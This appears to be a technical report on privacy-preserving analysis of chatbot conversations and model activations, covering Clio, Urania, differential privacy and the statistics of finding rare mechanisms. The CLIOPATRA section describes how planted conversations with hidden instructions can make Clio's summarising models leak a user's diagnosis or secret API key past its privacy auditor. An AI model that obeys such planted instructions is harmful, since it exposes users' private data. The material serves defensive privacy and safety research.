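A provider could offer some businesses a discount for taking part. Those that agreed would probably have less sensitive work than those that refused, but even a few hundred thousand of their agent runs would be better evidence than none. The provider should estimate the mechanism's rate separately for each kind of traffic and leave the rate blank where it has no eligible conversations.

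## Can conversations be studied in aggregate without exposing anyone?

Researchers can learn a lot from conversations without reading them. A company can use software to sort the conversations into groups, then show researchers only a description of each group and its size. This usually keeps individuals hidden, but a determined attacker may still be able to expose them. Adding random noise to the released numbers gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but loses some detail. In principle, this would also work for counts of features inside the model.

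### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the published version) reads each one and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for. The model is instructed to leave out private information.

Another model turns each answer into an embedding, and a standard algorithm groups nearby embeddings into clusters. Clio then discards every cluster that falls below a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts, called an aggregation threshold. Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one person may have hundreds of conversations about the same unusual subject.

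A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A model then scores each description for privacy, from 1 (could single out a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Analysts see the rest in a hierarchy, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow tasks.

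These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In one case, Anthropic used Clio to find a large group of accounts all generating search keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

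### How well it works and what it costs

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a similar set of chats about harmful subjects. The researchers also checked summaries of 200 real conversations against the originals by hand and judged 96% accurate.

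The automated auditor checked 5,000 real conversations, their summaries, and the resulting cluster descriptions for private information. About 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5 for privacy, and none scored below 4.

Clio's auditor correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Tamkin and colleagues made the private examples by adding fictional personal details to harmless descriptions. Their tests are good evidence that Clio rarely leaks recognisable details by accident, but they did not cover leaks that someone arranges deliberately.

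Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. Nearly all of that pays for the first reading of the conversations. Conversations in the reference deployment are twice as long, so at the same prices a run on a random sample of one million would cost about $740, and covering all 50 million daily conversations would cost about $37,000 a day.

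The published results cover only Claude's Free and Pro users, so Clio does nothing to fill the gap in business traffic.

Clio could also help with research on activations. A provider could run it only on conversations in which a certain feature fired, to learn what people were doing at the time. The provider could also use Clio to group the descriptions that a natural language autoencoder writes. However, Clio describes only what many conversations have in common, so it is poorly suited to finding rare behaviour.

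### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an outsider could use Clio to learn something private about one of its users. The paper appeared in March 2026, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference has accepted it.

Suppose an attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker opens several accounts and submits chats that mention the known facts, so that Clio is likely to group them with the person's conversation. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions meant to make Clio's models put the diagnosis in the cluster description.

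If Clio only publishes clusters of at least 50 conversations, an attacker can plant 49 in one cluster. Clio then publishes that cluster only if another conversation joins it, and that conversation is probably the target's. A minimum size normally hides each person among many others, but here the other 49 conversations are the attacker's own.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live service. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats as targets and added them to 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. A language model given the same facts as the attacker, but no output from Clio, guessed the right disease for 22% of the targets.

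The table shows how much better the attack did. The attacker can answer every time, guessing when Clio's output reveals nothing, or answer only when a cluster description names a disease.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct when always answering | Targets answered when free to abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
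| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, but Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so the Claude result is a better guide to the real service. With Claude, the attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Because there were only 17 answers, the true precision could be as low as about 84%, which would still be very bad for the people concerned.

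The attack gets harder as Clio analyses more chats, because the attacker's planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even at 2%, two people would have had their disease exposed.

Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automated auditor on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease. It rejected none of them and gave more than half the top score. Its explanations cited the lack of names and places and treated age, gender and illness as general information, although the combination can identify one person.

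The attack also worked outside medicine. In a small test with programming chats, the attacker knew a company's name and the type of app it was building. With Claude models, the attack recovered the company's secret API key from 56 of 100 chats.

### Outside researchers and an outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and listed fixes it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access to Clio.

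In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had let outsiders use the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the researchers chose the questions, while Anthropic ran the system and gave them only cluster descriptions and counts. Staff read every description before sharing it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

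The pilot produced results that nobody could have got from public data. For example, Anthropic reports that the Stanford group found people handing Claude consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of conversations. But nobody can read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has put them in the wrong group. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected this kind of error.

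Anthropic also warns against using clusters to measure how common something is, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead. Counting how often a known feature fires has an advantage over Clio's free-form descriptions because the feature is already a fixed category.

Before the release, Anthropic gave the cluster descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked them to identify users. After two weeks they had identified nobody, but they had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

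The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, so it could not test an attack that plants conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the conversations or what question to prepare for. Enough of the conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, cluster together and get past human review.

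Annamalai and colleagues disagree because outside researchers know the design of their own study, and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations to suit it. The attack might take millions of conversations, but the team cites claims that malicious actors routinely submit that many. The team also modified the attack so that the published description looks like an innocent request about research papers, so a human reviewer could easily miss it.

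Random sampling gives more protection than either side's argument implies. A sample of 250,000 conversations from a month of the reference deployment's traffic would include 1 in 6,000. An attacker would need to plant about 300,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample. The target's own conversation would also have only a 1 in 6,000 chance of being sampled, however many conversations the attacker planted.

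A study of a rare mechanism would lose this protection. Researchers would want every conversation in which the mechanism fired, so the study would include the target's conversation if the mechanism fired there. An attacker who knew how to trigger the mechanism could also make sure that the study included the conversations they had planted.

### Differential privacy

Exact counts can also reveal more than a provider intends. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% at "low" frustration and 29% at "medium". If the only other category is "high", readers can work out that it contains exactly one conversation, even if the provider withheld that number for being too small.

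Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise before anything is released. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

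Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Under differential privacy, any result is nearly as likely without a given record as with it. Epsilon (ε) sets how large the difference may be, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, such as one in a billion.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's conversation is in the data. The published result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. With epsilon at 1, that factor is about 2.7, so the attacker's confidence can rise to at most about 2.7%. With epsilon at 5, it could rise to about 60%.

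The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows, even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the dataset. Clio's minimum cluster size offers no such assurance, because it works only if the other people in the cluster are real.

Each new result weakens the privacy protection. If a provider publishes two results from the same conversations, each with an epsilon of 1, the combined epsilon is 2. But anyone can analyse a published result further without weakening the protection, provided they don't go back to the conversations.

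### Urania's keywords

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, which does much the same job as Clio with this guarantee. It turns conversations into embeddings and groups them with a differentially private clustering algorithm. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a minimum.

Next, a language model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts. Another model receives only the most frequent keywords and writes the description from them.

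The fixed keyword list is the main defence against planted instructions. The model that writes the description never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so an instruction planted in a chat can't make it repeat what a user wrote. At worst, the instruction can influence which five keywords the system picks for that chat.

The epsilon for the whole system is the sum of its parts:

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(cluster sizes) + ε(keyword counts).

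Choosing the keyword list from private conversations adds to this, by 1 in the main tests. Liu and colleagues ran those tests on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output.

| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

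Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at an epsilon of 17 but only about 300 at an epsilon of 5, the strictest setting, a loss of more than nine tenths. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering, which put some cluster centres where there were no conversations. Even at the strictest setting, a 1% suspicion could grow to 60%.

A language model chose Urania's descriptions over the non-private ones in 62 to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are weak evidence that Urania's descriptions are good.

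Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using a keyword list that contained every possible disease. At an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models. At 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Neither setting offers a meaningful formal guarantee, so the noise gave more protection against this attack than the proof guarantees. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers, but anyone can check the proof.

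Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so if someone has 20 conversations about the same illness, the epsilon for that person can be up to 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

### Counting inside secure hardware

Noise protects users from people who read the published results, but not from staff who can see the data beforehand. Google has tried to solve this with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that encrypt their memory and give outsiders evidence of which program is running.

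*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies the use of Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones. If users opt in, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them for processing in a protected environment. There, a small Gemma model assigns each transcript to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the counts and releases only these noisy totals.

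The system also controls which programs can decrypt the transcripts. Each upload lists the programs allowed to process it, and a separate key service, also in a protected environment, gives the keys only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the approved software appears in a public log, which outsiders can compare with the published code.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the key service enforces the limits by recording how much of the privacy budget each set of uploads has used. The record is in the same database as the keys, so an operator who tried to reset the record would destroy the keys and lose the data. The service also erases keys when they expire, which makes any remaining copies of the transcripts unreadable.

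Analysts can change the question the model answers, even to one designed to single out a particular person, because the noise protects the answer. Google could therefore ask new questions without a new privacy proof, though each result would still use some of the privacy budget.

The system does not prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to run. It also relies on the operator for the current time, so outsiders cannot verify that keys expire on schedule. Users also have to trust that the chip's maker is not working with the company that runs the service.

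Google's descriptions also differ on what the noise protects. Lagzdin and Ramage report an epsilon of 1 for each user, while Cheu and colleagues say the guarantee covers a single upload from a device. These guarantees are equivalent only if each user contributes one upload to a result.

### Noisy counts of features

A provider could count SAE features in a similar way, using the SAE's dictionary in place of Urania's fixed keywords. A protected environment would receive the activations, work out which features fired for each user, and add one to the total for each of those features. It would then add noise to the totals, release them, and delete everything else.

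Clio, Urania and Google's system count topics or keywords that a model assigns to text. None counts features from a model's activations, so the figures below are calculated for the reference deployment rather than measured on a working system.

The provider has to limit how much any user can add to the totals. Suppose it counts each feature at most once per user, and at most m features for each user. Removing one user then lowers up to m totals by 1 each. To hide that change, the provider can add noise to every total from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of a noise value z is proportional to

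e^(−|z|/b),

where b is the scale of the noise. Shifting one total by 1 changes the probability of a given result by a factor of at most e^(1/b), and shifting m totals changes it by at most e^(m/b). Differential privacy allows a factor of e^ε, so

m/b = ε, and therefore b = m/ε.

Liu and colleagues use a whole-number version of the same rule for their keywords, with m equal to 5. The next table applies it to feature counts with an epsilon of 1. The typical error is the standard deviation of the noise, which is about 1.4 times b.

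| Features counted per user (m) | Noise scale (b) | Typical error in each total | Users needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 140 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,100 | 71,000 |
| 131,072 (whole dictionary) | 131,072 | 185,000 | 1.9 million |

Suppose 50 different users set off the one-in-a-million mechanism in a day. If researchers count only the feature for that mechanism, an error of 1.4 hardly matters. If they count 5,000 features per user, the error is 7,100, which is far too large for them to detect those 50 users.

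Choosing the features at random doesn't help. Suppose 5,000 features fire for each user and the provider counts a random 50 of them. The noise falls by a factor of 100, but so does the average total for each feature. Researchers have to multiply the totals by 100 to estimate the true numbers, which multiplies the noise by 100 as well. Counting fewer features per user helps only if researchers can decide in advance which features they care about.

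Gaussian noise helps when m is large because it grows with the square root of m instead of m itself, though it requires allowing a small delta. With 5,000 features, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a billion, the standard formula gives a typical error of about 460 instead of 7,100. Counts of common features become much more accurate, but an error of that size would still hide a mechanism that affects 50 users a day.

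Counting conversations instead of users would require more noise. If the provider counted up to 20 conversations per user for each feature, one user could change a total by 20, so the noise would have to be 20 times as large. Without a limit, an automated account with a million conversations could change a total by a million, and enough noise to hide that would make the total useless.

The limit also makes the results harder to manipulate. An attacker with 100 accounts can raise a feature's total by at most 100, however many conversations those accounts submit. But someone who uses several accounts gets weaker privacy protection, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

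The protected environment has to group conversations by account to apply the limit. It therefore needs account numbers at least until it finishes counting, but it does not release them.

Frequent reports use up the privacy budget quickly. If a provider publishes daily totals for 30 days, each with an epsilon of 1, someone who uses the service every day has a combined epsilon of 30. To keep the combined epsilon at 1, the provider can divide each day's epsilon by 30, which makes the noise 30 times as large, or publish one total for the month.

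### What the totals can be used for

Noisy totals would be most useful for comparing features across large groups. For example, researchers could check whether a feature linked to evaluation awareness fires for a larger share of users after a new model comes out. They could also compare that share across languages or products with enough users.

False alarms would often distort the totals more than the noise does. The reference deployment's trigger would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day, and that number would vary by about 220 from day to day by chance. Researchers therefore could not detect the 50 real cases in the total, even if the total were exact. Someone would have to examine the flagged conversations to separate the real cases from the false alarms, and a system that releases only totals does not allow that.

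Counting combinations of features requires a separate total for each one. If 5,000 features fire for a user, they form about 12.5 million pairs, so researchers who want to know whether two features fire together should choose a few pairs in advance.

A provider could also release a noisy average of the activations. It would shorten any vector longer than a set maximum, to limit each user's effect on the average, and add Gaussian noise to each of the 7,168 numbers. With one vector from each of 10,000 users, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a billion, the length of the noise vector would be about 5% of the maximum. With 15 users, it would be about 37 times the maximum. The average might show which activations accompany a common behaviour, but it would be useless for a handful of rare cases.

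The dictionary can also leak information. If the provider trains its SAE on users' conversations, the features may reflect unusual things someone wrote. It would be safer to use a training method with its own privacy guarantee, or to train the SAE on public or synthetic text, although a dictionary trained on such text may describe real traffic less well.

### Where the counting would happen

Google's system is too small to run a model like Kimi K2 in its protected environment. It runs a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and Lagzdin and Ramage describe support for faster chips as future work. But the main model could run as usual outside that environment and send encrypted activations to it. An SAE with 131,072 features needs roughly a quarter as much computation per token as the Gemma model, so the counting step is realistic for a sample of traffic, though covering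 all of it would take a lot of hardware.

Users would get a weaker privacy assurance than they do from Recorder. Google never needs to see a Recorder transcript outside the protected environment, but a chatbot provider normally processes the user's text on its own servers, which also produce the activations. Secure counting can limit what researchers do with the activations, but it cannot prove that the provider kept no other copy. To prove that, the provider would have to run the whole service in protected hardware.

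The method could be particularly useful for business customers who don't let providers keep their conversations. A customer could count features in its own cloud account and send the provider only a noisy total. But if 1,000 customers each added their own noise to a count of one feature, the combined error would be about 45, compared with 1.4 if noise were added only once. A protected environment that all the customers trusted could achieve the smaller error by adding up the exact counts before adding noise. The provider would then have a good estimate of how many business users a feature fires for, but it would still have no business conversations in which to study the feature.

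## How many real conversations are left in which to observe a rare mechanism?

If the reference deployment fills one petabyte with single-layer activations from random conversations, it can expect about 35 cases of the one-in-a-million mechanism. A case is one conversation in which the mechanism fires. If the provider may keep only 30% of those conversations, the number falls to about 10, and researchers may fail to recognise some of them. Four quantities determine the result:

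expected cases = conversations stored × eligible share × firing rate × detection rate.

The eligible share is the part of the planned sample that the provider may keep and study. The detection rate is the share of cases researchers can recognise in the stored data. With a trigger, the first quantity is the number of conversations screened, and the detection rate is the share of cases the trigger catches.

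### What fits in a petabyte

Storing a petabyte costs about $18,600 a month at list price. The next table compares four ways to fill that space. It assumes that researchers recognise every case in a random sample, and that the trigger catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations.

| What the provider stores | Conversations stored | Traffic needed to fill 1 PB | Expected cases | Expected cases if 30% are eligible |
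|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 layers, random | 572,000 | 16 minutes | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| One layer, random | 34.9 million | 17 hours | 35 | 10 |
| SAE codes, random | 1.3 billion | 26 days | 1,300 | 390 |
| All 61 layers, triggered | 572,000 | 11 days | 460 | 140 |

The random all-layer sample has a 56% chance of containing no case of the mechanism. The triggered sample takes up the same space but draws on 571 million screened conversations.

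A weak trigger adds far fewer cases. OpenAI uses language models to search production conversations for signs that the user's mood is worsening. It found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If the rare mechanism were also twice as common in those conversations, a petabyte of all-layer snapshots from them would contain an expected 1.1 cases instead of 0.57.

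The last column of the table assumes that the provider fixes the sample size in advance and then removes ineligible conversations. The provider could instead keep recording eligible conversations until the petabyte is full. For one layer, this would take a little over two days, and the expected number of cases would return to 35. It would take 87 days for SAE codes and 38 days for triggered snapshots. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, it can never hold more than about 450 cases as codes or 360 as triggered snapshots, however much storage it buys.

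Recording for longer also can't make up for cases that occur mostly in ineligible business traffic. In the earlier example, where the rate in eligible traffic was one in six million, a petabyte of single-layer activations from eligible conversations would contain about 6 cases, all from consumers.

A low detection rate also leaves few cases. If the trigger catches only 12% of cases in real use, its petabyte contains about 69 cases before exclusions and 21 after. The 35 cases in the random single-layer sample are hard to find among 35 million conversations. A probe with the accuracy first assumed for the trigger would find 28 of them and raise 35,000 false alarms. If a language model then read the flagged text and performed as well as the second stage described earlier, about 25 cases and 350 false alarms would remain.

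### When the sample contains no cases

A sample without a single case still limits how common the mechanism can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent conversations is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a mechanism occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no examples is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Researchers who find no examples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same calculation to their work at OpenAI. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

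To rule out a rate of one in a million, the reference deployment needs 3 million conversations in which the mechanism doesn't appear. Storing their activations at one layer would take 86 TB and cost about $1,600 a month. A petabyte of single-layer activations without a case would put the rate below one in 11.6 million. A petabyte covering all layers would only put it below one in 190,000, so the mechanism could fire in 260 conversations a day and still not appear in the sample.

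These limits assume that researchers would recognise any case they stored. If they detect only a fraction d of cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). At a detection rate of 12%, the petabyte of single-layer activations could rule out only rates above one in 1.4 million. Nobody knows d in real traffic for a mechanism known only from the laboratory, so finding no cases may mean only that the probe doesn't work on real traffic.

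Discovering an unknown behaviour takes more data, since an auditor may overlook something that appears once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) assumed that their automated audit of ChatGPT conversations would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, the smallest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the limit from 3/n.

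At that rate the sample should contain 20 cases on average, so it is very unlikely to contain fewer than ten. By the same standard, the reference deployment would need 20 million conversations to discover its one-in-a-million mechanism. Storing their activations would take 0.57 PB for one layer or 35 PB for all layers.

### What researchers can do with 35 cases

If researchers find 35 cases, the 95% interval for the expected number in such a sample is 24 to 49, so they could report a rate between one in 1.4 million and one in 720,000. That is precise enough for most decisions about whether to study a mechanism further.

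Comparing two groups takes more cases. If the mechanism is twice as common in one language as in another, researchers would need about 68 cases in all to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding that many would require roughly 23 million conversations in each language, and storing their activations at one layer would take 1.3 PB. If the existing 35 cases came from two equally large groups of conversations, researchers would have only about an even chance of detecting a twofold difference.

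A single-layer archive of this size is too small to detect smaller differences. To detect a rate 20% higher in one group, researchers would need about 950 cases from 860 million conversations. Activations from those conversations would fill 25 PB at one layer but only 0.66 PB as SAE codes. Codes are therefore a good format for comparing rates, provided the mechanism is visible in them.

Thirty-five cases can do more for questions about the activations themselves, because researchers have millions of ordinary conversations for comparison. Suppose they measure a probe's score in every case and ask whether the average differs from normal. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the smallest difference they can detect with 80% power is

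2.8 ÷ √(number of cases)

standard deviations. With 35 cases that is about half a standard deviation, with 10 cases 0.9, and with the trigger's 460 cases 0.13. The last figure does not hold for scores related to the trigger, which are high by selection.

This formula applies to one probe chosen in advance. If researchers search through all 131,072 features of an SAE, some features will differ by chance, so the researchers need a much stricter threshold. With 35 cases, they could then reliably find only differences of one standard deviation or more. SAE features are usually zero, so their scores aren't bell-shaped and the true requirement may be different. Researchers could sensibly use half the cases to look for a pattern and the other half to test it, although that leaves only 17 or 18 for each step.

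### Many cases from a few users

All of these calculations treat the conversations as independent. That is a poor assumption if one person asks for nearly the same thing every day, or if one company's software sends the same instructions thousands of times.

A common correction divides the number of cases by a factor that depends on how similar each user's cases are:

effective cases = cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

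Here m is the number of cases per account, and ρ ranges from 0, if cases from the same account are no more alike than cases from different accounts, to 1, if they are identical. Suppose the 35 cases come from 7 accounts with 5 each. They provide as much information as about 12 independent cases at ρ = 0.5, and as 7 at ρ = 1.

In the second situation, the interval around 35 widens from 24–49 to 14–72. More importantly, researchers might mistake a habit of seven people for a property of the model. They should report the number of accounts next to the number of conversations and check whether a finding holds without the largest account.

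The 3/n limit is also weaker when many conversations come from the same users. If 35 million conversations come from 5 million users, and whether the mechanism fires depends entirely on the user, the sample size is effectively 5 million. Finding no cases would then show only that the mechanism affects fewer than one user in 1.7 million.

The provider can partly reduce this problem by spreading the sample over time. It could fill the petabyte with every conversation from a 17-hour period or with 2.3% of conversations over 30 days. If someone has 20 similar conversations in one afternoon, the 17-hour sample may include all 20, while the 30-day sample would include less than one on average. Spreading the sample doesn't help with an automated account that runs all month, so the provider also needs a limit per account and has to record how that limit changed each conversation's chance of selection.

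### Correcting for how cases were selected

A trigger makes a sample unrepresentative on purpose. Researchers can still use it to estimate how many cases exist if they know the chance that each stored conversation had of being selected. They give each case a weight equal to one divided by that chance:

estimated number of cases = sum of 1/π over the cases found,

where π is the selection probability. A case from a group sampled at 1% counts as 100, because on average it represents 99 similar cases that the provider didn't store.

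The plan is to keep every conversation above the trigger's threshold, 1% of those just below it and 0.1% of the rest. Over 30 days, the reference deployment has about 1,500 cases. In a hypothetical split, 1,200 of them are above the threshold, 150 are just below it and 150 are among the rest.

| Where the cases are | Cases | Share kept | Cases stored, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
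| Above the threshold | 1,200 | 100% | 1,200 | 1 |
| Just below | 150 | 1% | 1.5 | 100 |
| Everywhere else | 150 | 0.1% | 0.15 | 1,000 |

Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 1,500, the correct number, but any single estimate could be far off. In about 86% of samples, the last group contributes no case, and the estimates average 1,350. In the rest, the last group usually contributes one conversation, which adds 1,000 to the estimate. The standard deviation is about 400, and nearly all of it comes from the 150 cases in the last group.

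The weights also apply to averages of activations. A single case from the last group would receive over 40% of the total weight, so the average would largely reflect that one conversation. Researchers may prefer to report the triggered and random cases separately.

Weighting can correct for uneven sampling only if every case has some chance of selection. A provider that keeps only triggered snapshots can't estimate what lies below the trigger threshold. User reports have a similar problem, because nobody knows how likely a given user was to complain. The capture library from Yu and colleagues can drop requests when the link is overloaded, so its users must record the share dropped at each moment and include it in the selection probability π.

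A small random sample gives only a rough estimate of how many cases the trigger misses. Suppose researchers confirm 15 cases in a random 1% sample of a month's traffic and find that the trigger would have caught 12 of them. The 95% interval for its catch rate is 52% to 96%. If the trigger caught 1,200 cases that month, the true total could be between about 1,250 and 2,300. If the sample had contained 35 cases and the trigger would have caught 28, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 92%.

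Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same weighting for a different purpose. They fix a prompt and estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to it. To get more harmful replies, they add a vector to the residual stream that weakens the model's tendency to refuse. Each harmful reply x then counts as

p(x) ÷ q(x),

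where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it and q(x) is the probability that the altered one would. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. To avoid replies that the altered model could never produce, they can mix the two models' probabilities at each token. A reply that is likely in the original model but rare in the altered one gets a very large weight, so they also search for the alteration that makes the estimates most stable.

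A provider could use this to study one stored prompt in depth, although the altered runs are no longer natural rollouts. The provider can't learn from it which prompts people write, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

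### Too rare to release

An aggregation threshold can remove the cases that researchers want. Suppose the 35 cases come from 35 accounts and the provider releases nothing about groups of fewer than 50 accounts. The provider would then withhold this group, and random variation would bring it to 50 or more in only about 1% of samples. The threshold of 50 is an assumption, because Anthropic has not published the minimum sizes that Clio uses.

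To have a 95% chance of reaching the threshold, the provider would need to expect 62 cases, which would take 62 million conversations and 1.8 PB of single-layer activations. With the same 95% chance, one petabyte would be enough to release findings about mechanisms that fire at least once in about 560,000 conversations.

More cases may not be enough to pass the threshold if the system first sorts conversations by subject. The trigger's 460 cases would pass as a single group, but if they were divided evenly among 20 subjects, each group would have only 23 cases and the system would discard them all.

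Clio's definition of private information includes anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a 15-person business. If a mechanism fires only when one small company's staff use the model, a system that follows this definition should hide it, however many conversations are involved.

The provider could meet the threshold by merging the cases with similar conversations. This protects users but obscures the finding, because a description of 35 cases and 35,000 false alarms will be about the false alarms. Waiting for more cases works better if the provider is allowed to keep the earlier ones long enough, or can still add up totals after deleting them.

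The provider can publish a noisy count however small it is. If it counts accounts for this one mechanism with an epsilon of 1, the published count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, so it might publish 33 or 37 instead of 35. That noise is small compared with the sampling error. The count would confirm that the mechanism fires in real use, but only if the probe produces almost no false alarms.

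The count also can't show how the mechanism works. Researchers might next ask how many of the 35 accounts used a tool, wrote in English or received a refusal. If ten such counts share an epsilon of 1, each has a typical error of 14, so a true count of 20 might appear as 6 or 34. Researchers need individual snapshots to follow the mechanism from layer to layer, or to remove a feature and see whether the reply changes.

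### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

When a sample is too small to contain a behaviour, researchers can sometimes estimate its rate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt a continuous score based on p, the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A prompt can have a p of 1 in 10,000 even if the model refuses every time the researchers try it. The score is

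ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out probabilities that are very close to zero. Theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then log S(ψ) is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it. In a simplified example, one prompt in 100,000 scores above 3 and one in a million scores above 4. Each extra point makes a prompt ten times rarer, so the extended line puts one prompt in 100 million above 6.

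Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also predicted how often prompts would exceed a given probability when none had done so in the test set. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average.

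That is useful accuracy for an event nobody has observed, but the conditions were favourable. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

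The method fails when the small sample doesn't include the riskiest kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which 0.32% of prompts were optimised to extract a password. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the 44 describes only the common prompts, so extending it can't reveal the rare ones. The method could miss one-in-a-million mechanisms for the same reason, since they may depend on an unusual kind of task rather than an extreme version of an ordinary task.

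Their remedy is to train the model so that its forecasts become accurate. That may make a model safer to deploy, but it doesn't help researchers who want to know how an existing model behaves. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested only the forecast of the highest score, so it is still unknown how accurate Jones and colleagues' frequency forecasts are on real traffic.

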